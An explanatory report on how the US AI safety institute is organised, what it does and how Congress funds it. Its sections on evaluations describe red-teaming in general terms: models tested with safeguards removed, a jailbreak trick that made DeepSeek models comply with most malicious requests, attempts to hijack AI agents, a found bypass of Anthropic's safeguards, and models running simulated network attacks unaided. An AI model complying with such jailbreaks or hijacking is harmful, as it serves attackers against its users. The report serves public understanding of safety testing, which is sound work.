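# Funding the US AI Safety Institute: the Budget Debate and the Party Divide

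## What is a government AI safety institute, and how does Congress pay for one?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and develops methods and standards for that testing. The United States has had one since late 2023, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It has operated on about $10 million a year while its duties have grown. Politicians, AI companies and advocacy groups disagree about whether that is enough, and some doubt that taxpayers should fund such testing at all. The disagreement is partly along party lines, in Congress and among voters, though which side each party takes depends on the question.

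### How an institute differs from its neighbours

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes had three traits in common. They were technical government institutions, their mandate was the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy in general, and they had no regulatory powers.

The staff of the US institute can test an AI model and publish what they find, but they cannot require developers to do anything, and they need a developer's consent to test a model before its release. NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes "voluntary agreements" with developers and help for industry with "voluntary standards". A regulator, by contrast, can order a company to do something and punish it for refusing. The European Union's AI Office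 evaluates models and has a unit for AI safety, much as an institute would, but according to Araujo and colleagues it also regulates the whole AI market in the Union and can enforce its rules. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) offers an American comparison, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose researchers crash vehicles into walls, publish the data and prescribe national standards. When the US government does use compulsion on AI, other officials hold the power. The Commerce Department restricted exports of Mythos and Fable, two models from the AI company Anthropic, in 2026, and the institute was only peripherally involved, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

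AI safety institutes more closely resemble standards bodies. The International Organization for Standardization, for instance, publishes technical documents that committees of experts have agreed on, and leaves it to others to check products against them. An institute works on standards too, but its staff also test particular models. Because of this overlap, some critics have called the institutes potentially redundant, as Araujo and colleagues report. The American institute is also housed within NIST, which was a standards agency for more than a century before it had an AI institute.

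Much of the same testing happens outside government. AI companies have safety teams that can examine a model throughout its training and press for changes before release, but these teams answer to an employer with a product to sell. Private evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, also test models for dangerous abilities. According to Araujo and colleagues, companies and a few nonprofits built up this kind of testing in late 2022 and early 2023, before any government institute existed. They think government adds bargaining power and information. A company may open its models to an institute because it fears stricter rules if it refuses, and other agencies may give an institute sensitive material that a nonprofit would never see. Araujo and colleagues concede that institutes have also worked closely with the industry, which might affect their impartiality.

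### Origins and names

The British government set up the first AI safety institute. It announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in time for the international AI safety summit it hosted in November. The United States announced its own institute at the summit on 1 November, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI 2023). Japan followed in February 2024, and by that October Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or a similar body.

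The US institute owes its existence to the executive branch. In *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the Commerce Department explained that it would set the institute up through NIST, to support the responsibilities that President Biden had given the department in an executive order earlier that week. Congress passed no law to create it. The institute has since had three names:

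| Name | In use from |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute (AISI) | 1 November 2023 |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | 3 June 2025 |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Autumn 2026 |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the second name in a press release, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The third is part of a wider change in vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Reuters was using the new name by 12 October in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which reported a plan to transfer three of the institute's senior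 officials. The institute itself stayed at NIST, at least formally, since NIST issued a notice on 24 November, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), under the heading "NIST CAISSI".

In this report, "the US institute" means the American body under all three of its names. "The UK institute" means its British counterpart, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

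### The path of the money

The federal government budgets by fiscal year (FY), which runs from 1 October to 30 September. Each fiscal year is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so FY2026 began in October 2025.

The president starts the budget cycle with a budget request, which proposes spending for the whole government. Each agency supports its part of the request with a detailed submission, and NIST (2025) filed its submission for FY2026 in June 2025. Congress can ignore these documents and often does. For FY2026, it gave NIST's main research account about $1.2 billion, $492 million more than the president requested, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget-analysis service.

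Authorization is a separate process, handled by different committees. An authorization is a law that establishes a body or programme and sets out its duties. It may also set a spending ceiling, but it does not provide any money. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill to establish an AI center by amending a 2020 law, would be an authorization if Congress passed it.

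The money comes from an appropriation, a law that provides funds for a fiscal year. The House and Senate each have an appropriations committee with twelve subcommittees, and the subcommittee for Commerce, Justice, Science and related agencies handles NIST's funding. Each chamber's committee drafts its own bill and explains it in a report. The FY2026 reports are *House Report 119-272* and *Senate Report 119-44*.

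Appropriations bills mostly fund accounts, which are large sums set aside for a general purpose. One paragraph of the Senate Appropriations Committee's FY2026 bill provides $360,000,000 for economic development assistance, "to remain available until expended", and the paragraphs for NIST follow the same pattern. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) lists these accounts in a table with columns for the request, the Senate bill, the House bill and the final law. NIST has one row for research, one for construction and a few for manufacturing programmes, but there is no row for the US AI Safety Institute.

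The institute's name appears in the explanatory statement that accompanies the spending bill. Negotiators from the House and Senate write this statement once they have agreed on a single bill, to tell each agency how to divide its total. The statement does not become law when the president signs the bill, but agencies usually follow it because the same committees will write next year's bill.

Congress seldom finishes its spending bills by 1 October, so it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally carries forward the previous year's funding and usually forbids agencies to start anything new. President Trump signed the FY2026 act on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year. In FY2025 Congress never passed a regular act and funded the government through a continuing resolution to the end of the year. It also wrote no new explanatory statement, which left agencies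 freer than usual to decide how to divide their money.

The last step is the agency's spending plan, in which NIST's managers divide each account among laboratories and programmes. They send the plan to the appropriations committees. The Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, releases the money in instalments and can slow its release. A unit inside NIST does not have a budget in the ordinary sense until this stage.

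### An invented example

Suppose Congress authorizes up to $20 million a year for a new testing centre at NIST. In the same year, it passes an appropriations act that gives NIST a lump sum of $1 billion for all its research and does not mention the centre. In the explanatory statement, the negotiators write that NIST may use "up to $10 million" of the lump sum for the centre. NIST's other laboratories have rising costs and the centre is slow to hire, so NIST's director gives it $7 million in the spending plan.

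Nobody in this example has defied Congress, because both figures were upper limits that nobody was obliged to reach. Appropriators were supposed to provide no more than $20 million, and NIST was supposed to spend no more than $10 million. The remaining $3 million stays in the lump sum, where NIST can spend it on other research. A supporter of the centre could still truthfully say that Congress had authorized $20 million, and a member of the appropriations committee could claim credit for $10 million. People use all these kinds of figures in the debate over the US institute, so it matters which kind a speaker means.

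If the budget were late and a continuing resolution covered the first three months of the fiscal year, NIST would keep funding the centre at the previous year's rate. If the centre had spent $6 million that year, it would get about $1.5 million for the quarter. A new centre would normally have to wait until Congress passed the full-year budget.

If the negotiators had written "no less than $10 million" instead of "up to $10 million", they would have set a minimum rather than a maximum. The director's $7 million would then be too little, and $12 million would be allowed. Under "up to", any amount from zero to $10 million is allowed, but $12 million is too much.

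Congress used both phrases for FY2026. Federal Budget IQ quotes the explanatory statement as providing "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" for work through the US institute. The statement therefore set a minimum for NIST's AI research as a whole, but only a maximum for the institute. Even the minimum was binding only by custom, because Congress put it in the explanatory statement rather than in the act, where it would have been legally binding.

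### Funding without an authorizing law

Congress can fund the institute without having created it because the institute is part of NIST. NIST's founding statute dates from 1901 and gives the agency wide powers to do research on measurement and standards. Congress added AI to those tasks in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST may spend its research account on any work within its powers, and it may organize the people who do that work into a named centre with a director. House rules restrict appropriations for unauthorized programmes, but the House often waives them, and they no longer matter once the president has signed an act. Congress also continues to fund many programmes whose authorizations have expired.

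This arrangement leaves an institute insecure. The Supreme Court decided a very similar case, *Lincoln v. Vigil*, in 1993. The Indian Health Service had used lump-sum funding to run a programme for disabled Native American children in the Southwest. Congress had repeatedly heard about the programme but had never provided for it in a statute. When the Service stopped treating the children directly, their families sued. The justices ruled unanimously that the decision belonged to the agency. They held that when Congress appropriates a lump sum without restricting its use in the law itself, committee reports on how to spend the money create no legal duty.

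The same reasoning would apply to the US institute for as long as it has no statute. A commerce secretary can rename it with a press release, as Lutnick did, and can change its priorities, move its staff or close it. The yearly appropriations acts for Commerce, Justice and Science limit this power modestly. They have long required agencies to notify the appropriations committees fifteen days before spending money on reorganizing or renaming an office, which gives members of Congress time to object but no veto. The institute's supporters in Congress have therefore tried to codify it, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. This would write the institute into law, so that only another law could abolish it.

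A statute establishing an agency protects the agency's existence better than its budget. The Minority Business Development Agency, another part of the Commerce Department, has had such a statute since 2021. In March 2025 President Trump ordered it and several other bodies to drop every function that the law did not require and to cut the rest to the legal minimum. Congress nonetheless gave the agency $50 million for FY2026. The administration has requested $3.5 million for FY2027 to shut it down, according to the Congressional Research Service.

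## What do these institutes do?

Testing is the central work of AI safety institutes. Araujo and colleagues sort their other activities into research, standards and cooperation, each of which either improves the tests or spreads their results. Governments also ask the institutes for advice.

### The main functions

A test, or evaluation, gives a model a set of tasks and measures how many it completes. Some tests measure abilities that could be dangerous if misused, such as breaking into computer networks or working with pathogens. Others check safeguards, the training and filters that should make a model refuse to help with such things. The UK institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems, the most capable models of their time, over two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In one of its tests, "The Last Ones", a model has to carry out an attack on a simulated company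 network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute announced the first success by any model in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Araujo and colleagues, some analysts think the institutes focus too narrowly on severe risks and neglect fairness and bias, or national competitiveness.

Test methods need research because a raw score is hard to interpret. A model that solves 73% of a set of hacking puzzles may or may not be a danger to a real company. The UK institute has therefore tried to express ability in human time. A model's "time horizon" is the length of the cybersecurity tasks it can complete with a given reliability, such as 80%, measured in the hours a human expert would need. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024,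 according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier it had put the doubling time at eight months. Such a large revision suggests the estimate is still rough, though newer models have so far beaten the projections. The US institute has worked on the statistics of testing. In its technical report AI 800-3, it argues, according to NIST's summary, that evaluators should choose an explicit statistical model for analysing their results. Without one, it is hard to tell whether one AI model is better than another or only scored higher by chance on the questions used.

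The institutes turn some of this research into guidelines for other testers. On 24 November 2026 the US institute published a draft on how to evaluate "uplift", and NIST is now collecting public comments on it. Uplift is how much access to a model improves a person's performance. An evaluator might measure it by giving the same laboratory problem to two groups of people and letting only one group use the model.

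Advice to government can be practical. The British government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how, in June 2026, staff of the UK institute helped other officials use frontier models to find flaws in the government's own code. The US institute has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI models at the time of purchase.

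Institutes in different countries also work together. An international network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The next month, the American and British institutes published the results of their joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model. They collaborated again in July 2026 to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, a test cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

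### How an institute gets access to a model

An institute can test a released model through an ordinary customer account, but it would learn little about dangerous abilities because the model would refuse many of the tasks. To find out what a model can do at its most capable, testers need a version with the safeguards switched off. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, only the developer can supply that version.

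Developers give this help voluntarily. At the November 2023 summit where Britain and the United States launched their institutes, several leading companies agreed in principle to let governments test new models before and after release. But Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the companies had not yet given the UK institute a model before releasing it.

The US institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Under these memoranda of understanding, the companies would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and it would give them feedback on possible safety improvements.

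An institute can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. The developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. But the institute usually has to wait until the weights are published, and by then nobody can take them back.

### One evaluation from start to finish

The UK institute, for example, tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI provided a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and the institute tested it from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Both models ran without the safeguards against hacking that OpenAI applies in public use.

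The institute chose to study the threat of an AI model attacking a well-defended company without human help. Its existing tests had become too easy for this purpose, and evaluators learn less about new models from a test that the best models can already pass. One of these tests, The Last Ones, simulates a small network with weak defences and a route deliberately left open for the attacker to find. AISI reported that by May 2026 a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was completing it in 6 of 10 attempts and had also completed the institute's other simulated network in 3 of 10.

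The institute therefore spent five months on a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the computer network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and experts at the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on computer security, reviewed the design. The network has many of the defences that a careful company would use. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the builders did not plant a way in. This made the test more realistic, but it also meant nobody could be sure beforehand that the network could be beaten. If every model had failed, the institute could not have told whether the models were weak or the task was impossible.

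In each run, the testers gave a model a starting point inside the simulation and one objective, to take administrator control of the part of the network used for research. The models had no internet access and had to plan the attack themselves. The institute ran three models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
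| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

A hardware fault unrelated to the test cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The costs cover using the model but not the much larger cost of building the network. The medians are a better guide to GPT-6.2 Astra's usual performance than its best run, which featured in headlines, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

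A model that succeeds in twelve out of twelve runs may still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of the same result. But the difference between 78% and 100% hardly matters to an attacker who can try again for $168.

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, is informative because the other two models showed that a route existed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Sol might have found one with more time or better instructions. The institute also saw the newer models form hypotheses about the network's defences, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in the institute's earlier simulations.

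The institute's published results for Zero Energy compare models with each other, not with human attackers, although it had estimated that an expert would need 20 hours for The Last Ones. Some news coverage compared the model's five hours with the institute's five months, but Thesis9 notes that the model was solving the test while the institute was building it.

The result has other limits, most of which the institute listed itself. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether the models would have escaped notice. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the institute turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and that the software lacked the latest security updates. A setup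 error also gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. The institute plans to separate the two stages in the next version, testing models once from outside the network and once from a foothold within it.

These flaws all made the attack easier, or at least less realistic. Other features of the test may have led the institute to underestimate the models, and it described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". It did not try larger budgets or a human expert who could steer the model. Zorz reports that it also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, known as uplift, which is the subject of the American draft guidelines.

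An institute normally shares its findings with the developer before publishing them, so that the company can correct errors and fix weaknesses. In this case, OpenAI had little time to act on the findings before the launch. It published the model's system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, on 17 November, four days after the tests ended. In the card, OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its own scale. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. The UK institute concluded that its results supported the rating.

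AISI published the results on 1 December as a blog post and a technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The test was pre-deployment, but the public learned the results two weeks after the release.

### American evaluations of Chinese models

The US institute has published a series of evaluations of Chinese models, as President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 required. The first, released on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks.

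NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models did worse than American ones. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When the testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The institute also tried to hijack AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks for a user. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as those running on American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party as the American models did.

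The same announcement quotes Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who credited the president's plan and said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Such language made it easier to dismiss the evaluation as propaganda. Eric Hartford, a developer of open-weight models, argued soon afterwards that the report was political rather than scientific, and that it contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware in DeepSeek's models. The institute had instead measured how easily outsiders could misuse or mislead the models. Readers of Lutnick's statement could easily confuse this vulnerability, which is a real weakness, with evidence that DeepSeek intended harm.

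The institute evaluated a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. Because the model's weights were public, the institute could run it on cloud computers that the institute controlled. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American models.

The institute calculated that figure using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ, and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. A computer can estimate all the abilities and difficulties at once from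 a large table of successes and failures. The institute used 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

CAISI (2026) reported the results on a scale where each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve about 93% of tasks on which DeepSeek V4 had an even chance. DeepSeek V4's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

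By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models that were only two months old. The disagreement comes largely from the choice of tasks. The institute reported nine benchmarks in detail. On six of them, covering science, mathematics and one kind of software work, DeepSeek V4 was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5. The gap was between 33 and 39 points on the other three, which were a set of abstract puzzles, a set of hacking challenges and PortBench, a test of rewriting programs in another programming language.

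The institute had good reasons to include them. Its puzzles and PortBench were not public, so a developer could hardly have trained a model on the answers, as can happen with public tests. The institute also committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw any results. But it built PortBench itself and had not yet published a full description, so outsiders had to trust that part of the evaluation. For the hacking challenges, it estimated DeepSeek V4's score from a sample of the tasks. The eight-month figure is best read as a reasonable estimate that would change with a different set of tests.

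In 2025, CAISI reported that an American model could match DeepSeek's best for 35% less money on average. In 2026, it listed among its key findings that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, which counts against the suspicion that it simply writes what the administration wants to hear.

The UK institute's report on the Astra models examined whether a new American product could do something dangerous, and it needed OpenAI's cooperation. The American reports on DeepSeek instead assessed how far a foreign competitor had come and how safe its products were to use. They needed no cooperation from the industry and could embarrass only a Chinese company. The joint evaluation of Kimi K3 resembles both, since it tested a Chinese model for the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

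### What the institutes cannot do

The Kimi K3 assessment also shows how little an institute can do about an alarming result. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the two institutes reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to carry out cyberattacks, and that it could occasionally take over a small, weakly defended network by itself. The institutes could only warn people, because neither had the power to order Moonshot to keep the weights private or improve the safeguards first.

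American and British developers decide whether to hand over a model, which version to provide and how long the institutes have to test it before the launch. Developers may keep changing the model or its safeguards after the tests, so the public may get something different from what the institute examined. If the testers find a serious danger, they can tell the developer and other parts of government, but they cannot block the release.

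An institute that depends on a company's goodwill also has a reason to avoid losing it, because the company might refuse access to its next model if the institute published a damaging report without warning. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this affects what the institutes publish, so the concern about impartiality that Araujo and colleagues raised in 2024 is hard to settle.

### Does testing change what developers do?

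The best public evidence of the institutes' work concerns repairs to safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with the two institutes. OpenAI said that the US institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user, and that the company had fixed both within one business day. It also said that the UK institute had submitted more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, and that some of them had led to changes. Anthropic wrote that government testers had found a general method of getting around its safeguards, and that it had redesigned the safeguards instead of just blocking that method.

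Both companies had an interest in appearing responsible, and they chose which cases to describe. But they admitted specific flaws in their own products, which makes their accounts somewhat more credible. The accounts show that the institutes' testers found problems the companies' own staff had missed, and that the companies then acted on those findings.

The evidence from the Zero Energy test is weaker. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told the Guardian that after the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the company launched the model with tighter safeguards for high-risk cybersecurity requests and extra vetting for customers who wanted fewer restrictions. The changes came after the test, but that does not show that the test caused them. OpenAI also had its own reasons to be cautious. Before releasing its first Astra model, it had warned, based on its own preliminary tests, that it could not rule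 out a "Critical" level of ability.

There is no known case in which a developer cancelled or postponed a release because of an institute's findings. Such a case could have gone unreported, because institutes share many results privately and companies rarely explain all their reasons for a delay.

Organizations defending their own networks may get more immediate use from the tests. Zorz reported that when the UK institute published the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to reconsider their risk assessments. Organizations could act on that advice regardless of what OpenAI did with its models.

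## How much has the United States spent on its institute?

Neither Congress nor NIST publishes a running total of the US institute's spending. Judging by the limits Congress has set and the few figures NIST has released, the institute probably cost no more than about $40 million in its first three fiscal years, which ended in September 2026. About $30 million of that would have come from NIST's regular budget and the rest from a federal technology fund. Most of the known figures are upper limits, so the true total may be lower.

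The table shows the amounts for the institute, with NIST's total in brackets. Where a cell has only a NIST total, that sum covers everything NIST does.

| Fiscal year | Request | House bill | Senate bill | Enacted | Other money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None | None | None | Up to $10 million (NIST: $1.46 billion) | About $10 million, reportedly |
| 2025 | Nearly $50 million (NIST: $1.5 billion) | Draft lapsed | Draft lapsed | No new figure (NIST: $1.16 billion) | $4.3 million, possibly part of the sum above |
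| 2026 | NIST: $832 million | NIST: $1.28 billion | $6 million (NIST: $1.6 billion) | Up to $10 million (NIST: $1.85 billion) | None listed |
| 2027 | $27 million (NIST: $854 million) | NIST: $1.3 billion | Draft, no vote yet | Stopgap at the 2026 rate | None listed |

### The first $10 million

The institute began without a budget of its own, so NIST had to start it with the money and staff it already had. The Commerce Department announced the institute in November 2023, a month into fiscal year 2024. President Biden had sent Congress his budget request for that year in March, and the appropriations committees had drafted their bills over the summer.

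The institute's first designated funding came with the FY2024 appropriations act, which Biden signed on 9 March 2024. The explanatory statement allowed NIST to use up to $10 million to establish the institute, less than 1% of the $1.08 billion that NIST's research account received that year.

Two days later, the Biden administration asked for nearly $50 million in FY2025 for the institute and related AI work at NIST, about five times the FY2024 limit. No president has asked for more since.

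Congress never acted on that request. Both appropriations committees drafted bills for FY2025 in the summer of 2024, but neither became law. On 15 March 2025 President Trump signed a full-year continuing resolution. It kept most Commerce Department accounts at their FY2024 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). NIST's research account fell by $223 million, or about a fifth, but the whole reduction came from dropping earmarks, which members of Congress obtain for particular projects, usually in their own states or districts. NIST's own laboratories still had about $857 million to share, the same as the year before.

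The continuing resolution therefore did not fund the institute's planned expansion, but it did not cut the existing funding either. Without a new explanatory statement, NIST did not have to give the institute exactly $10 million. The amount was probably close to that, since a year later NIST put the institute's base funding at $11 million.

The institute also seems to have received some money from outside the annual bills. The Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration (GSA) manages, pays for improvements to federal agencies' computer systems. In 2024 it reportedly awarded NIST about $10 million for the institute. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists a $4.3 million transfer from GSA in FY2025 for "IT modernization", without mentioning the institute. The fund usually pays its awards in instalments, so the transfer may have been part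 of that award, but it could have been for an unrelated project. NIST lists no such transfer for FY2026 or FY2027.

If the award was as large as reported, it equaled a year of the institute's regular funding. But it was a one-time award, and an agency cannot safely hire permanent staff with such money.

### FY2026: Congress rejects a cut to NIST

The public argument over FY2026 funding was about NIST as a whole, and the institute was a small part of it. The Trump administration proposed cutting NIST by $325 million from its FY2025 level, as MeriTalk reported, which would have been a 28% reduction. The administration complained that NIST had funded awards "for the development of curricula that advance a radical climate agenda", a complaint unrelated to AI testing.

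Other figures for the proposed cut are smaller because they leave out NIST's manufacturing and construction programmes. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*, a summary that credits Democrats with defeating "extreme Republican riders", put the cut to research and standards work at $150 million. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* implies a cut of only about $100 million to the research account. The two documents may have measured from different starting points.

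Republicans controlled both appropriations committees, and neither accepted the cut. In July 2025 a House subcommittee proposed $1.28 billion for NIST, nearly $123 million more than in FY2025. The Senate committee proposed $1.6 billion and approved its bill 19 to 10 on 17 July, according to *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill* (Friedman, 2025).

In its report on that bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee provided $6 million for the institute, $4 million less than the FY2024 limit, but also gave NIST more to do. It encouraged the agency to build the capacity to test the most capable models before release, and to work towards such tests with companies during FY2026. It directed NIST to prioritize abilities that could cause "large-scale catastrophic harm", and to publish regular unclassified assessments of foreign models, including Chinese ones.

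The committee may have expected the institute to cost more than the $6 million. It separately kept funding for NIST's basic AI research at the FY2024 level, and it did not forbid NIST to spend some of that money on the institute.

House and Senate negotiators then settled on at least $55 million for NIST's AI work and up to $10 million for the institute. The Senate committee had written that it "provides" $6 million for the institute. The negotiators' figure was higher, but it was only an upper limit.

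NIST counts the institute's money in its AI total, so the two figures overlap. NIST could have reached the $55 million minimum by giving the institute the full $10 million and spending $45 million on other AI research, or by spending all $55 million on other AI research and nothing on the institute.

NIST set its AI budget for FY2026 at $56 million. In a later submission, it gave the institute's existing base as $11 million, about a fifth of the AI total. Both figures are $1 million higher than those in the explanatory statement. Inflation explains little of the difference, since NIST's adjustment for rising costs would add less than $200,000 to a $10 million programme. NIST has not explained the extra $1 million. It may have added the money to its AI work and spent it on the institute. The negotiators may also have meant their limit to cover only the expansion of the institute's work, not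 everything NIST spends on it.

Congress passed the Commerce, Justice and Science bill in a package with two others. The House approved the package 397 to 28 on 8 January 2026, and the Senate approved it 82 to 15 on 15 January. The White House had endorsed the package on 7 January, even though it gave NIST more than twice what the president had requested.

These votes are almost no evidence of what members thought of the institute. The Commerce, Justice and Science bill alone was worth $78 billion, nearly 8,000 times the institute's limit. Members were also voting on the FBI, NASA, the weather service and much else, and no member would have decided how to vote on the package because of $10 million for AI testing.

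### Where NIST's extra money went

NIST's total funding rose 60%, from $1.16 billion in FY2025 to $1.85 billion in FY2026, but earmarks account for $663 million of the $690 million increase. NIST passes that money on for projects that members of Congress have chosen, so it cannot use it to test AI models. The increase therefore doesn't show that Congress had plenty of new money for the institute and chose not to provide it.

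The research account, which pays for the institute, shows the effect most clearly. All amounts in this table are in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Research account | Earmarks | Left for NIST's own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,080 | 223 | 857 |
| 2025 | 857 | 0 | 857 |
| 2026 | 1,249 | 405 | 844 |
| 2027, president's request | 729 | 0 | 729 |
| 2027, House committee bill | 1,000 | 275 | 725 |

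Without the earmarks, NIST had about $13 million less for its research in FY2026 than in FY2025, but its AI budget rose from $51 million to $56 million and its quantum budget from $62 million to $90 million. That left less for other work, and the budget for basic measurement science and services, the agency's traditional business, fell from $389 million to $332 million. When the research total is flat, NIST can expand the institute only by taking money from its other laboratories, whose directors and supporters may object.

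### The request for $27 million

For FY2027, the Trump administration proposed more than doubling the institute's funding, to $27 million. In its submission, NIST requested $16 million on top of the $11 million base. The total is 2.7 times the FY2026 limit but well below what Biden sought for FY2025.

AI was the only item for which NIST requested a programme increase, and all of that increase was for the institute. The administration asked for $854 million for NIST as a whole, 54% less than Congress had provided for FY2026. Dropping the earmarks would account for most of the reduction, but excluding them, NIST's funding would still fall by about 28%. The request would cut quantum research by 32% and biotechnology by 35%, and would end federal funding for a $175 million programme that advises small manufacturers.

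NIST justified the request by citing "rapidly expanding demands" on the institute. About $11 million of the new money would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models to identify their abilities, their weaknesses and any threats they pose to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, with the stated purpose of "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

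According to the submission, NIST would use the increase to create 34 posts, including five for AI research scientists, five for AI evaluation scientists and two for senior specialists in offensive cybersecurity.

 

NIST would fill the 34 posts gradually, so it expects only 25 staff-years of work from them in the first year. Salaries and benefits would take about $5 million of the $16 million. Research contracts and other outside services would take another $5 million, and equipment and communications nearly $4 million.

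In return for the increase, NIST plans to publish eight evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029. Without it, NIST plans to publish four in 2027 and five a year from 2029. The targets don't measure the quality of the reports, but Congress can check whether NIST meets them.

### Two bills and a stopgap

The House subcommittee's bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (House Appropriations Committee, 2026), would give NIST $1.3 billion. As usual, the paragraphs on NIST do not mention the institute. The full committee approved the bill on 13 May 2026 by 32 votes to 28, along party lines according to Bloomberg Tax's *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026).

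The House total is about $446 million above the president's request, all of it for earmarks and the manufacturing programme that the president wanted to end. House Appropriations Committee Democrats calculated that NIST's research would get $725 million outside the earmarks, which is $119 million less than in FY2026 and about $4 million less than the president requested. NIST could still give the institute $27 million from that sum, but it would have to cut its other laboratories slightly more than the administration had planned.

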